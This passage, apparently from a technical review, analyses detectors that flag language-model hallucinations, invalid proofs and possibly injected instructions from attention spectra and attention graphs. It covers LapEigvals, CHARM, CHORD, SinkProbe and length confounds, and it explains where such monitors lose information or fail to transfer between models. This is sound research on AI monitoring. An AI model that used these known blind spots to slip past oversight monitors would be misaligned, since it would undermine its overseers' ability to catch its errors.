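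The conjecture is still open, as Weisstein notes in *Haemers Conjecture*, but Xiang proved a weaker version in collaboration with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5. *Almost all graphs are determined by their generalized spectrum* (2026) shows that the spectrum of a graph, together with that of its complement, determines almost every graph. The complement has an edge wherever the graph has none. Xiang had shown earlier, in *Natural graph spectra* (2026), that a single spectrum can also be enough if it comes from a suitable matrix. A long fixed sequence of operations on the adjacency matrix produces that matrix, and Xiang describes the spectrum as "quite complicated".

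Almost every directed graph shares its eigenvalues with another graph that is not a reordering of it. Reversing every edge transposes the adjacency matrix, which preserves its eigenvalues, and *One can almost never hear the shape of a digraph* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a random directed graph is almost never a reordering of its own reverse. Causal attention is an extreme case, because without each token's attention to itself, all the eigenvalues of the attention matrix are zero, whatever the other weights are.

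### Counting the lost weights

A proof of the original conjecture would not help a monitor much, because the conjecture concerns graphs whose edges are either present or absent. Attention weights vary continuously, and their spectrum is certain to lose information.

Three tokens are enough to see it. The symmetrised Laplacian of "the cat sat" has two non-zero eigenvalues, and for any three-token text these depend only on the sum of the three attention weights between different tokens and on the sum of their squares. Here the sums are 1.4 and 0.70. Other weights have the same sums, for example:

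| | "cat" to "the" | "sat" to "the" | "sat" to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original head** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Another head** | 0.45 | 0.627 | 0.323 |

Both Laplacians have eigenvalues 0, 0.568 and 0.832. No reordering turns one head into the other, since the weights themselves differ. In the original head, "sat" attends more to "cat" than to "the", and in the other it gives "the" almost twice as much attention as "cat". A continuous range of heads shares these eigenvalues, because three numbers with a fixed sum and a fixed sum of squares lie on a circle.

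For 1,000 tokens, the symmetrised Laplacian has 499,500 free weights but only 999 free eigenvalues, so the weights can vary in 498,501 dimensions without changing the spectrum.

Rotations account for this number exactly. A 1,000-dimensional space has 999 × 998 / 2 = 498,501 independent rotations that leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) in place, which are the ones that keep every row of a Laplacian summing to zero. Softmax makes every visible weight positive, so a small enough rotation keeps them all positive and produces another valid attention matrix. Every head with 1,000 tokens whose Laplacian has no repeated eigenvalues therefore belongs to a 498,501-dimensional family of heads with the same Laplacian spectrum.

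The same rotations appear in Xiang's proof. Two graphs agree on both spectra used in the proof exactly when an orthogonal matrix that leaves the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged turns one adjacency matrix into the other. Adjacency matrices contain only zeros and ones, and for almost all graphs only reordering the vertices produces another such matrix, but continuous weights are not restricted in this way.

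### From lost information to missed cases

The count proves that a spectrum loses information, but a monitor may not need what is lost. A thermometer reading leaves out nearly everything about the motion of the molecules in a patient's body, but it still shows a fever. Similarly, if wrong answers go with unusually concentrated attention, a few eigenvalues could be enough to catch them.

To prove that a summary cannot answer a monitor's question, one needs two runs that have the same summary but require different verdicts. The four-token pair is an example when the question is which instruction the last token attended to and the summary is the spectrum of the symmetrised Laplacian. Any detector that receives only the summary must treat the two runs alike, however it works.

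Information theory makes this general. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Let Y be the correct label of a run, X the model's internals, S a summary computed from X, and V a verdict computed from S. The data-processing inequality states that

I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; X).

A larger classifier or more training examples can bring the verdict's accuracy closer to the limit that S sets, but raising that limit requires another source of information, such as the text or the hidden states.

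The limit is easier for a monitor to use when stated in terms of error rates. Let δ be the largest difference, over all sets of possible summaries, between the share of bad runs and the share of good runs whose summaries fall in the set. A detector flags the runs whose summaries fall in one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most δ. If δ is 0.4, a detector that catches 90% of bad runs must also flag at least half of the good ones.

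This limits only the best possible detector. A classifier trained on a few thousand labelled answers may well learn more from ten informative numbers than from a million raw ones, so a richer input can lower its score.

### Identical attention, different values

Keeping the complete attention matrix would remove the losses described so far, but it would not show what information passes between tokens. Suppose two models have the same weights, except that every value vector in the last layer of one model has the opposite sign. Given the same text, the two models compute identical attention matrices in every head of every layer, because the change doesn't affect any query or key. Yet the heads of the last layer add opposite vectors to the hidden states, and the models generally predict different next tokens. Neither the full set of attention matrices nor any statistic computed from them, including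 a spectrum, can distinguish these runs.

Something similar can happen in one head of a single model. Queries and keys have fewer dimensions than hidden states, so the hidden states for two texts can differ in ways that change the value vectors but not the queries or keys. The head then attends identically to both texts but passes on different content. As with a change of routing, attention in later layers may reveal the difference, but isn't guaranteed to. This matters most when a model attends to the right sentence in a document but misreports it.

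### Layer and head labels

Practical detectors discard token identities but usually keep track of which layer and head each value came from. LapEigvals, for instance, lists the eigenvalues of all heads in a fixed order, so its classifier can learn that a high value matters in one head but not in another.

Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, made a comparison that gives some idea of how useful these labels are. They computed LLM-Check's AttentionScore in layer 32 of Mistral-7B-instruct, first averaging it over the heads as usual, then giving the separate head scores to a logistic regression classifier. The AUROC rose from 0.615 to 0.730 on questions about films, from 0.640 to 0.686 on mathematics problems, and from 0.416 to 0.672 on WinoBias, which tests for gender stereotypes in interpreting pronouns. Some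 of the gain must come from training, since the averaged score uses no labelled answers. On WinoBias, reversing the averaged score would alone have raised the AUROC to 0.584.

The drawback is that such a detector is tied to one model. Head 7 of layer 12 may attend to the document in one model and to punctuation in another, and models also differ in how many heads they have. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on models from two of the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families and tested them on the third. LapEigvals scored at chance, for example 0.498 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.502 on Qwen3-14B, averaged over seven benchmarks.

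Head labels can't be the whole explanation, because trained detectors that use hidden states did hardly better, at about 0.50–0.52. The coordinates of hidden states are also labels, and a given coordinate has no common meaning across models, so discarding that information can help. In a smaller test, Deng and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one model's raw hidden states scored 0.47–0.52 on another model. When they weighted the hidden states by the distances between tokens, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates, the score rose to 0.62–0.67. Adding relations between layers and between blocks of coordinates raised it to 0.69–0.73.

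The full method, CHORD, learns these relations instead of fixing them in advance, and is trained on source models that it treats as unseen. It averaged 0.794 on Llama-3.2-3B, where the best training-free method scored 0.707.

### The Weisfeiler-Leman test

A summary can ignore token order without being a spectrum. The Weisfeiler-Leman test, a method for telling graphs apart, starts by giving every node the same colour. In each round, every node gets a new colour that depends on its old one and on how many neighbours it has of each colour. If two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different.

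The test separates the star from the square and point in one round, because the star has one node with four neighbours and four nodes with one, whereas the other graph has four nodes with two neighbours and one with none. But it can't separate a hexagon from two triangles, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so all the nodes stay the same colour. Eigenvalues can separate these two graphs, since they are 2, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −2 for the hexagon, and 2, 2, −1, −1, −1 and −1 for the triangles. Neither method is stronger in general.

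Graph neural networks follow the same procedure with vectors in place of colours. In each step, called message passing, every node uses learned functions to combine its own vector with those of its neighbours. Two nodes that start with equal vectors and always receive equal messages keep equal vectors, so without further information the network can't distinguish the hexagon from the triangles either.

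An attention graph also has a weight on each edge and a self-attention weight for each token. With these as inputs, a single step can distinguish the two four-token matrices, because the token that receives token 4's largest weight has a different self-attention weight in each matrix.

### CHARM

CHARM, the detector of Frasca and colleagues, is a graph neural network of this kind. Each token is a node, and an edge connects it to an earlier token if at least one head gives that token more than 0.05 of its attention. Each edge carries the attention weights from all heads in all layers (1,024 numbers for Llama-2-7B) and a mark for whether the earlier token belongs to the prompt or the response. Each node carries the token's self-attention weights and, optionally, its hidden state from one layer. After one to three rounds of message passing, the network scores each token, or averages the tokens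 to score the whole response.

The mark supplies one of the labels that every spectrum lacks. It doesn't distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's, because both are part of the prompt. A designer could add another mark that does.

Frasca and colleagues prove that CHARM can reproduce two earlier detectors to any desired accuracy. One is Lookback Lens, which takes a response token's average attention to prompt tokens in each head and divides it by the sum of that average and the token's average attention to response tokens. In the proof, the message function copies an edge's weights into one of two slots, depending on whether the edge is marked as prompt or response. Adding up the messages gives the total attention to each part, and adding up the marks gives the number of tokens in each. A small neural network can then approximate the ratio from these totals, as long as the texts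 have a maximum length.

The other is LLM-Check. To reproduce it, the network does not use the messages. It approximates the logarithm of each self-attention weight, then averages over the tokens and then over the heads of a layer. The approximation requires a positive lower limit on the weights, because the logarithm is unbounded near zero.

These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. The proof for Lookback Lens also assumes a graph with no threshold, whereas the experiments dropped weak edges. Neither proof covers LapEigvals, which would be harder to reproduce because it starts from the attention each token receives. CHARM's messages go from a token to the later tokens that attend to it, so no token directly collects the attention it receives.

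The experiments used two kinds of task. For answers based on a document (NQ) and news summaries (CNN), Llama-2-7B-chat had the correct facts in its prompt, and the detectors had to find the individual tokens that were wrong. Frasca and colleagues kept all parts of a response on the same side of the split between training and test data, which the original Lookback Lens study had not done. For the films, WinoBias and mathematics questions, the detectors judged whole responses from Mistral-7B-instruct. The AUROCs were:

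| Detector | NQ | CNN | Films | WinoBias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CHARM, attention only** | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
| **CHARM with hidden states (layer 24)** | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.808 |
| **Best probe on hidden states** | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| **Lookback Lens** | 0.719 | 0.744 | – | – | – |
| **LLM-Check, heads kept separate** | – | – | 0.730 | 0.672 | 0.686 |
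| **LapEigvals** | – | – | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.736 |

The better version of CHARM ranks first on every dataset, but it leads the best rival in the table by only 0.010 to 0.033. It leads LapEigvals by more, 0.037 to 0.074, though Frasca and colleagues kept at most 20 eigenvalues per head, while the original LapEigvals study used up to 100.

Adding hidden states helped on WinoBias and mathematics, where the prompt doesn't contain the answer, and hurt on NQ and CNN, where it does. The extra input can only add information, so the drop on NQ and CNN must come from training. Frasca and colleagues suspect that the network learned accidental correlations.

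On WinoBias, the attention-only version scored 0.704, compared with 0.741 for LapEigvals. It received thousands of individual weights, but not all the weights used to compute the eigenvalues, because the experiments also left out every edge between two prompt tokens. The missing edges may explain the lower score, or the eigenvalues may be easier to learn from.

To measure how much the edges contribute, Frasca and colleagues trained a version without them. On CNN, the AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708. On mathematics, using hidden states from layer 32 (which worked better there than layer 24), it fell only from 0.817 to 0.806. Which tokens attend to which seems to matter a lot when the model has to stick to a document, but little when it has to calculate.

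However, most of the edges can be dropped without losing accuracy. On NQ, raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.1 cut the edges per text by 96%, from about 198,000 to about 7,500. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of accuracy, went from 0.401 to 0.410. This supports the objection to the counting argument: a summary can lose nearly all the weights and keep what the task needs. Unlike a spectrum, though, the thresholded graph keeps the strong weights together with the tokens they connect.

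CHARM itself takes about a millisecond per text, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of edges, as ffabffrasca points out. But it needs the individual attention weights, which standard serving software discards.

It also does much worse on a task it wasn't trained for. When trained on NQ and tested on CNN, it scored 0.641, compared with 0.686 for Lookback Lens. In the other direction, it scored 0.655 and Lookback Lens scored 0.620. The detectors lost much of their accuracy even though the language model, and therefore each head's role, was the same in training and testing.

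## Detecting factual errors from attention spectra

Attention spectra predict wrong answers fairly well when researchers train and test a detector on the same model and the same kind of question. Accuracy falls when either changes. Some of the accuracy may also come from the length of the text rather than from how the model handles facts.

### LapEigvals on six sets of questions

In each attention head, LapEigvals finds the tokens whose sink score most exceeds their self-attention weight. Binkowski and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5, which has about 4 billion parameters. The models answered quiz questions (TriviaQA and NQ-Open), reading-comprehension questions (SQuADv2), conversational questions about a passage (CoQA), questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and questions from a hallucination benchmark (HaluEvalQA). TruthfulQA has 817 questions,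 and the other datasets have between 3,610 and 10,000 each.

The prompt gave five short examples and asked for the briefest possible answer. GPT-4o-mini then compared each answer with the reference answers and marked it as correct, incorrect or a refusal. Binkowski and colleagues discarded the refusals, trained a logistic regression classifier on 80% of the remaining answers and tested it on the other 20%. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on two simpler sets of features: the largest self-attention weights in each head, and the log-determinant of each head's attention matrix. They also tested AttentionScore, which combines the log-determinants without any training. The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B were:

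| Features | CoQA | HaluEvalQA | NQ-Open | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LapEigvals** | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |
| **Largest self-attention weights** | 0.782 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| **Log-determinant of each head** | 0.769 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| **AttentionScore (untrained)** | 0.493 | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.541 |

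LapEigvals beat both simpler classifiers in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, but its lead is modest. On TriviaQA, a classifier using only the self-attention weights scores 0.843, and including the attention that tokens receive from others adds only 0.046. Three of the four exceptions are on TruthfulQA, where the test set has at most 164 answers and differences of a few hundredths mean little.

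Even an AUROC of 0.889 leaves many errors undetected. If the detector's scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 53% of wrong answers at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At 0.791, the score on SQuADv2, it would catch about 31%.

AttentionScore did little better than guessing, scoring 0.49 to 0.59 across the three models. The same log-determinants scored 0.69 to 0.85 when a classifier could weight each head separately. Self-attention probably rises with errors in some heads and falls in others, so combining the heads cancels much of the signal. However, in the later SinkProbe study, Binkowski and colleagues obtained 0.64 to 0.77 for AttentionScore, partly with the same models and datasets, and they don't explain the difference.

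The LapEigvals study also compares individual heads, but in a way that favors its method. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 91% of heads, compared with 80% for the log-determinant. But the researchers counted a head's ten largest eigenvalues from the same text as ten separate examples. A larger sample makes the same difference look more significant, so this counting could explain the gap between 91% and 80%.

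Other checks are more reassuring. On TriviaQA, a classifier using the 5 largest Laplacian eigenvalues per head beat one using the 100 largest self-attention weights. Rewording the prompt made little difference, with AUROCs between 0.882 and 0.895 across four prompts. Classifiers that used every layer outperformed those that used only one, and the best single layer varied from model to model, so the signal isn't confined to one layer.

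Errors were also easier to detect when the model sampled its answers at a higher temperature, a setting that makes it choose unlikely tokens more often. This held even with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Some of those errors may occur only because the model happened to sample an unlikely token, and a monitor could also find these by checking token probabilities. The comparison includes only attention-based methods, so it doesn't show whether LapEigvals adds anything to that check.

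### Moving to another dataset

Binkowski and colleagues then trained LapEigvals on one dataset and tested it on the others, still with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Trained on | CoQA | HaluEvalQA | NQ-Open | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The same dataset** | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |
| **TriviaQA** | 0.702 | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.773 | – | 0.522 |
| **CoQA** | – | 0.790 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.629 |
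| **TruthfulQA** | 0.590 | 0.552 | 0.529 | 0.569 | 0.631 | – |

A classifier trained on TriviaQA scores 0.818 on NQ-Open, another set of quiz questions, almost matching the 0.827 of a classifier trained on NQ-Open itself. The score drops by 0.128 when moving from TriviaQA to CoQA, and on TruthfulQA the classifier performs close to chance. TruthfulQA's small size may explain why it makes a poor training set, but not why a classifier trained on thousands of TriviaQA answers fails on it. TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, which the model has seen many times, so the internal signs of these errors could differ from those of a bad guess.

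The simpler features usually transferred less well between datasets than LapEigvals. From TriviaQA to CoQA, the self-attention weights scored 0.577 and the log-determinants 0.565. But on TruthfulQA, both did better than LapEigvals, scoring 0.616 and 0.572.

### Separating the prompt from the answer

LapEigvals and SinkProbe don't use the boundary between prompt and answer. Lookback Lens uses it to compare each answer token's average attention to the prompt with its average attention to the answer so far. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) use it in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* to compute a score called topological divergence, which measures how weakly attention connects the answer to the prompt. They define the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them, and set distances within the prompt to zero.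 The score is the smallest total distance of any set of connections that links every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens.

Suppose "the" is the prompt and "cat sat" is the answer. The shortest connections are from "cat" to "the", with length 0.4, and from "sat" to "cat", with length 0.5. The total is 0.9, or 0.45 per answer token. An answer's score is low when each of its tokens attends strongly to some earlier token, and high when their attention is spread thinly.

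In the SinkProbe study, Binkowski and colleagues gave all these features to the same kind of classifier. They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, two of which consist of mathematics problems. For three of the models, the average AUROCs over the seven datasets were:

| Features | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 | Mistral-Nemo (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SinkProbe** | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.830 |
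| **Topological divergence** | 0.786 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| **Lookback Lens** | 0.783 | 0.822 | 0.826 |
| **LapEigvals** | 0.778 | 0.809 | 0.813 |
| **Log-determinant of each head** | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.793 |
| **Largest self-attention weights** | 0.765 | 0.799 | 0.781 |
| **AttentionScore (untrained)** | 0.688 | 0.716 | 0.688 |

In the 23 of 28 combinations where SinkProbe scored highest, its lead over the next-best method was typically about 0.01. In most cases that is less than the standard deviation across the five rounds of cross-validation. On the UMWP mathematics problems with Llama-3.2-3B, SinkProbe scored 0.757 and the log-determinants scored 0.809, a larger gap than any of SinkProbe's leads.

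Binkowski and colleagues conclude that sink scores are the signal underlying the other methods. The near-tie is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each token's attention weights sum to 1 and the features therefore can't vary independently. If a head moves attention to a sink in the prompt, the sink score rises, self-attention tends to fall, and the balance of attention between prompt and answer shifts. A classifier could detect the change from any of these features, regardless of which one is connected to the error. The features could also all vary with something else, such as length.

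SinkProbe needs only 1% to 4% of its features, but the dropped features may be just as informative, because the classifier's penalty tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. With Mistral-Nemo, the classifier kept 82 of 12,800 features on one set of mathematics problems and 510 on NQ-Open. SHAP, another method for ranking features, spread importance more widely, although its top features were largely the same.

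### When the prompt contains the answer

The boundary seems to matter more when the answer should come from a document. Bazarova and colleagues tested topological divergence on questions about documents and on news summaries. Their detector averages that divergence over at most ten heads, chosen with a small labelled set. With Mistral-7B, it scored 0.96 on SQuAD, 0.89 on CoQA and 0.76 on MS MARCO, which has long answers. It scored only 0.66 and 0.60 on two sets of summaries. LLM-Check, the method behind AttentionScore, scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on the same five tasks.

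To test the boundary between prompt and response, they replaced the score with the minimum total edge weight needed to connect all the tokens, including those in the prompt. On CoQA, the AUROC fell from about 0.9 to 0.75 for one model and 0.60 for another. On MS MARCO, it fell from 0.65 and 0.76 to below 0.4 for both, so the new score ranked most pairs of answers in the wrong order. Frasca and colleagues found something similar with CHARM, where knowing which tokens attend to which helped much more with summaries than with mathematics.

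Many of the selected heads are copying heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. When there is no earlier occurrence, they attend to the first token instead, and Bazarova and colleagues saw this more often in hallucinated answers. Sinks might therefore accompany unsupported statements because these heads have nothing to copy. This explanation fits their score only if attention to a real match is usually even stronger than attention to the first token, since strong attention to any prompt token counts as a close connection.

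The copying heads were useful even without labelled hallucinations. Averaging the score over the four strongest ones gave 0.89 on CoQA with Llama-2-7B and 0.77 with Mistral-7B. On MS MARCO, the results were 0.62 and 0.66, slightly below those of a much simpler detector that uses the entropy of the model's output probabilities. With Mistral-7B, that detector also scored higher than the full method on one set of summaries (0.71 to 0.66) and tied with it on the other.

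Like the prompt mark in CHARM, this boundary doesn't separate the system instruction from the user instruction, so it can't distinguish the four-token matrices A and A′. If tokens 3 and 4 are the answer, 0.6 of token 4's attention goes to the prompt in both matrices. The shortest connections have lengths of 0.5 for token 3 and 0.6 for token 4, so the topological divergence is 1.1 in both.

### How length enters the features

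The later a token comes in a text, the more tokens it has to divide its attention among. If a head spreads its attention evenly, token i gives itself a weight of 1/i, however long the text is. The average attention a token receives depends on both its position and the length of the text:

| Token | Self-attention weight | Sink score in a 100-token text | Sink score in a 200-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
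| **1** | 1 | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| **10** | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| **50** | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| **100** | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

The AttentionScore of this head is −3.6 for 100 tokens and −4.3 for 200. Its tenth-largest LapEigvals eigenvalue is −0.024 for 20 tokens and −0.0001 for 200. These values change even though the head follows the same rule at every length. Real heads attend less evenly, but a longer text still gives every method more tokens from which to pick the largest values. A classifier can therefore learn about length from features that don't explicitly measure it, and this will improve its AUROC whenever wrong answers tend to be longer or shorter than correct ones.

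Dahlem and colleagues measured this tendency on three benchmarks. The correlation between an answer's length and whether it was a hallucination was +0.70 on HaluEval, −0.21 on MedHallu (a set of medical questions) and −0.13 on TruthfulQA. Length alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu and only 0.56 on TruthfulQA. The HaluEval score is higher than any in the LapEigvals tests.

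That comparison is not quite fair to LapEigvals. Dahlem and colleagues ran their models on answers supplied by the benchmarks, whereas Binkowski and colleagues asked the models to write their own brief answers. Length may predict errors much less well in that setting, but Binkowski and colleagues did not include a length baseline that could confirm this. Length can also confound detectors that don't use attention. Dahlem and colleagues cite two papers on this problem. Santilli and colleagues (2025) showed that length distorts the ranking of detectors when it affects both their scores and the grading of answers. Janiak and colleagues (2025) found that simple length rules can match complex detectors under standard automatic grading.

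### What remains under length control

To remove the effect of length, Dahlem and colleagues first sort the answers into groups of similar length. Each group must contain at least 25 pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer. Within each group, they fit a straight line that predicts the detector's score from length, then subtract the prediction from the score. They compute the AUROC in each group and average the results, giving more weight to groups with more pairs. By this measure, length alone has an AUROC of about 0.50.

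The procedure lowered AUROCs by up to 0.28. The AUROC for conductance, which measures how well a head connects different parts of a text, fell by 0.13 on HaluEval with Pythia-160M. Features based on hidden states lost about 0.09, and the entropy of the output probabilities did not drop. Dahlem and colleagues' own features, based on conductance and the second singular value, kept AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84. On HaluEval, AUROCs for newer models with up to 8 billion parameters were 0.66 to 0.79. On TruthfulQA, every method stayed close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.57.

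Some signal therefore seems to survive, but these figures are still biased upward. For each feature, Dahlem and colleagues report the higher of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so no feature can score below 0.5, and pure noise would average about 0.53 with 150 hallucinated and 150 correct answers. A real detector would first need labelled examples to determine whether high or low values indicate hallucination.

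On HaluEval, the control also leaves few usable comparisons, most of them between answers of medium length, because only a few per cent of the shortest answers are hallucinated, compared with about 99% of the longest. The main comparison includes LLM-Check among its baselines but not LapEigvals or SinkProbe, so we don't know how much of those two methods' accuracy would remain under the control.

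Dahlem and colleagues also tested whether their features depend only on how much attention each token receives. They compared each attention matrix with random matrices that preserved those totals. Conductance then detected errors barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.57, while the second singular value still reached 0.72 to 0.80. So conductance mostly measures the same thing as sink scores, but the singular value contains further information about errors.

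### A signal that changes direction

Whether hallucination is more common at low or high conductance depends on the dataset. On HaluEval, 47.5% of hallucinated answers are in the third of answers with the lowest conductance, while on MedHallu, 45.1% are in the third with the highest. If conductance were unrelated to hallucination, both figures would be about 33%.

Dahlem and colleagues interpret the reversal as two kinds of failure, in which the model attends to too few tokens or spreads its attention too widely. They may be right, but length could produce the same pattern. Hallucinated answers are longer than correct ones on HaluEval and shorter on MedHallu, and in heads that attend mostly to nearby tokens, conductance falls as a text gets longer. Any effect of length that the control failed to remove would therefore shift the results on the two datasets in opposite directions.

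The direction also varied within datasets. Conductance differed in the same direction across every length group in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Dahlem and colleagues estimate that a monitor would need 50 to 100 labelled examples to set the direction and threshold for each new kind of text. Without those examples, a detector tuned on quiz answers could flag the correct answers to medical questions.

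### Moving to another model

Labelled examples from one model are of little use for another. In cross-family tests by Deng and colleagues, LapEigvals averaged 0.50 across eight target models and seven benchmarks. Their detector, CHORD, averaged 0.804 and ranked first in all 56 tests, while the best training-free method averaged 0.715.

Their version of LapEigvals symmetrises the attention between a selection of tokens and takes the smallest non-trivial eigenvalues of a normalised Laplacian, whereas the original doesn't symmetrise and takes the largest eigenvalues of a Laplacian. They had to change something, because the original can't run on a model with a different number of layers or heads. But the chance-level result applies only to their version, and another adaptation might do better.

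A further test suggests that detectors perform worse when the model changes than when the questions change. Deng and colleagues kept the model fixed, trained each detector on six benchmarks and tested it on the seventh. The existing trained detectors, including LapEigvals, scored between 0.64 and 0.68, up from about 0.50 when the model changed, and CHORD scored 0.780. No test changed both the model and the benchmark, as would happen if a monitor were used with a new model on a new task.

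CHORD uses hidden states, so its success doesn't extend to attention spectra. Its advantage also depends on a training procedure that repeatedly treats one of the source models as unseen, and on a mechanism for relating layers, tokens and parts of the hidden states. Its average fell to 0.727 without the training procedure and to 0.708 without the mechanism, both close to the best untrained method's result. CHORD did best on calls to software tools (0.856) and worst on short programs (0.734), where correctness depends on what happens when the code runs.

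### Obtaining the attention weights

The attention-based detectors all need weights that FlashAttention discards, but some of their features are much easier to recover than others. Lookback Lens needs only each answer token's total attention to the prompt. A server could obtain this by adding one coordinate to every value vector, set to 1 for prompt tokens and 0 for answer tokens. The weighted sum that the head already computes would then include the total, so the server wouldn't have to build the full attention matrix.

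Software can also compute self-attention weights and sink scores without storing the full matrix, although Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that SinkProbe would need specialised code to run efficiently. Topological divergence is more demanding because finding the shortest connections requires the individual weights between each answer token and the tokens before it. Bazarova and colleagues still found their detector about seven times as fast as SelfCheckGPT, which has the model answer again and checks whether the answers agree, even when SelfCheckGPT generated only one extra answer.

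A monitor can avoid most of this work if its classifier uses few features. The 38 features that SinkProbe kept for Llama-3.2-3B on one set of mathematics problems come from at most 38 of the model's 672 heads, so the server could skip the other heads. On NQ-Open, however, the classifier kept 204 features, so a monitor that recorded only the heads chosen for mathematics might miss heads it needs for quiz questions.

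## Detecting invalid proofs, wrong tool calls and injected instructions

One wrong step can invalidate a proof, and one wrong argument can make a tool call fail, even when the model has all the facts it needs. Noël has used the symmetrised attention graph to look for both kinds of error, and related work extends the method to malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. The reported accuracies are often higher than for factual questions, but in several experiments something other than the error could explain much of the result.

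### Four numbers per layer

In Noël's *Geometry of Reason*, a language model reads a finished proof, and a program computes four numbers for each layer. The program symmetrises the attention matrices, averages them over the heads and forms the Laplacian D − W. The first number is the Fiedler value, which measures how well connected the tokens are.

The other three combine the Laplacian with the layer's hidden states. A text of n tokens gives n eigenvectors, ordered by their eigenvalues from λ₁ = 0 to λₙ, and each eigenvector assigns one number to every token. Strongly connected tokens have similar numbers when the eigenvalue is small, but can have very different ones when it is large. By analogy with sound, small eigenvalues are treated as low frequencies and large ones as high. For each frequency, multiplying every token's hidden state by that token's number and adding the results gives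 one vector. The squared length of this vector, eₘ, is the energy of the hidden states at frequency m.

The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) is the share of the total energy in the upper half of the frequencies. Spectral entropy measures how widely the energy spreads. If pₘ is the share of the energy at frequency m, the entropy is

−Σ pₘ log pₘ,

which is 0 when all the energy is at one frequency and log n when every frequency has the same amount. Smoothness is

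1 − Σ λₘeₘ / (λₙ Σ eₘ),

which is close to 1 when tokens that attend strongly to each other have similar hidden states.

Because they use hidden states, these three numbers contain information that the eigenvalues lack. The four-token matrices A and A′ have the same Laplacian eigenvalues, although token 4 attends mainly to the user instruction in A and to the system instruction in A′. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, equal to 1 for the system instruction and for token 4, and 0 for the other two tokens. The four summaries are then:

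| | A | A′ |
|---|---|---|
| **Fiedler value** | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| **HFER** | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| **Spectral entropy** | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| **Smoothness** | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Smoothness is higher for A′ because token 4 attends more to the instruction it resembles. If token 4 resembled the user instruction instead, the values in the two columns would be swapped. So a monitor can't tell from these numbers which instruction the head attended to more unless it also knows the hidden states.

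The energies also carry limited information about content because, like singular values, they stay the same if all the hidden states rotate together. They can reflect that two tokens have similar hidden states, but not that both represent a false statement.

### Valid and invalid proofs

Noël tested the method on 454 proofs of competition problems from a benchmark called MiniF2F. The proofs are written for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters read them, so the experiment measures what happens when a model reads a proof, not when it works one out. The best summary for each model separated valid from invalid proofs by a wide margin:

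| Model | Best summary | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | Fiedler value, layer 0 | 3.02 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | HFER, layer 11 | 2.97 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | HFER, layer 30 | 3.00 |
| **Qwen2.5-0.5B** | Spectral entropy, layer 0 | 2.93 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | HFER, layer 26 | 2.43 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini** | Smoothness, layer 25 | 3.30 |
| **Mistral-7B** | Smoothness, layer 26 | 2.09 |

If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 3 would mean an AUROC of about 0.98. A single threshold, chosen on the full dataset, classified 85.9% to 94.9% of the proofs correctly. Accuracy was 82.8% to 85.9% under nested cross-validation, which is a fairer test because the summary, layer and threshold are chosen on one part of the data and accuracy is measured on another. With a single split into training, validation and test sets, accuracy was 73.6% to 83.5%.

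Some of the strongest signals come from layer 0, the first layer. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, where the strongest signal is in layer 30, HFER in layer 0 has a d of 2.88. A model has done almost no computation by that point, so it is unlikely to have worked out whether a proof is sound. The signal more plausibly comes from differences in vocabulary or formatting.

One obvious source of such differences in the dataset is authorship. Humans wrote all 154 proofs originally labelled valid, and language models wrote all 300 labelled invalid. Noël later relabelled between 33 and 51 of the model-written proofs as valid. Even with the new labels, a detector that classified every human proof as valid and every model proof as invalid would be right 89% to 93% of the time, which is better than the spectral method did in nested cross-validation.

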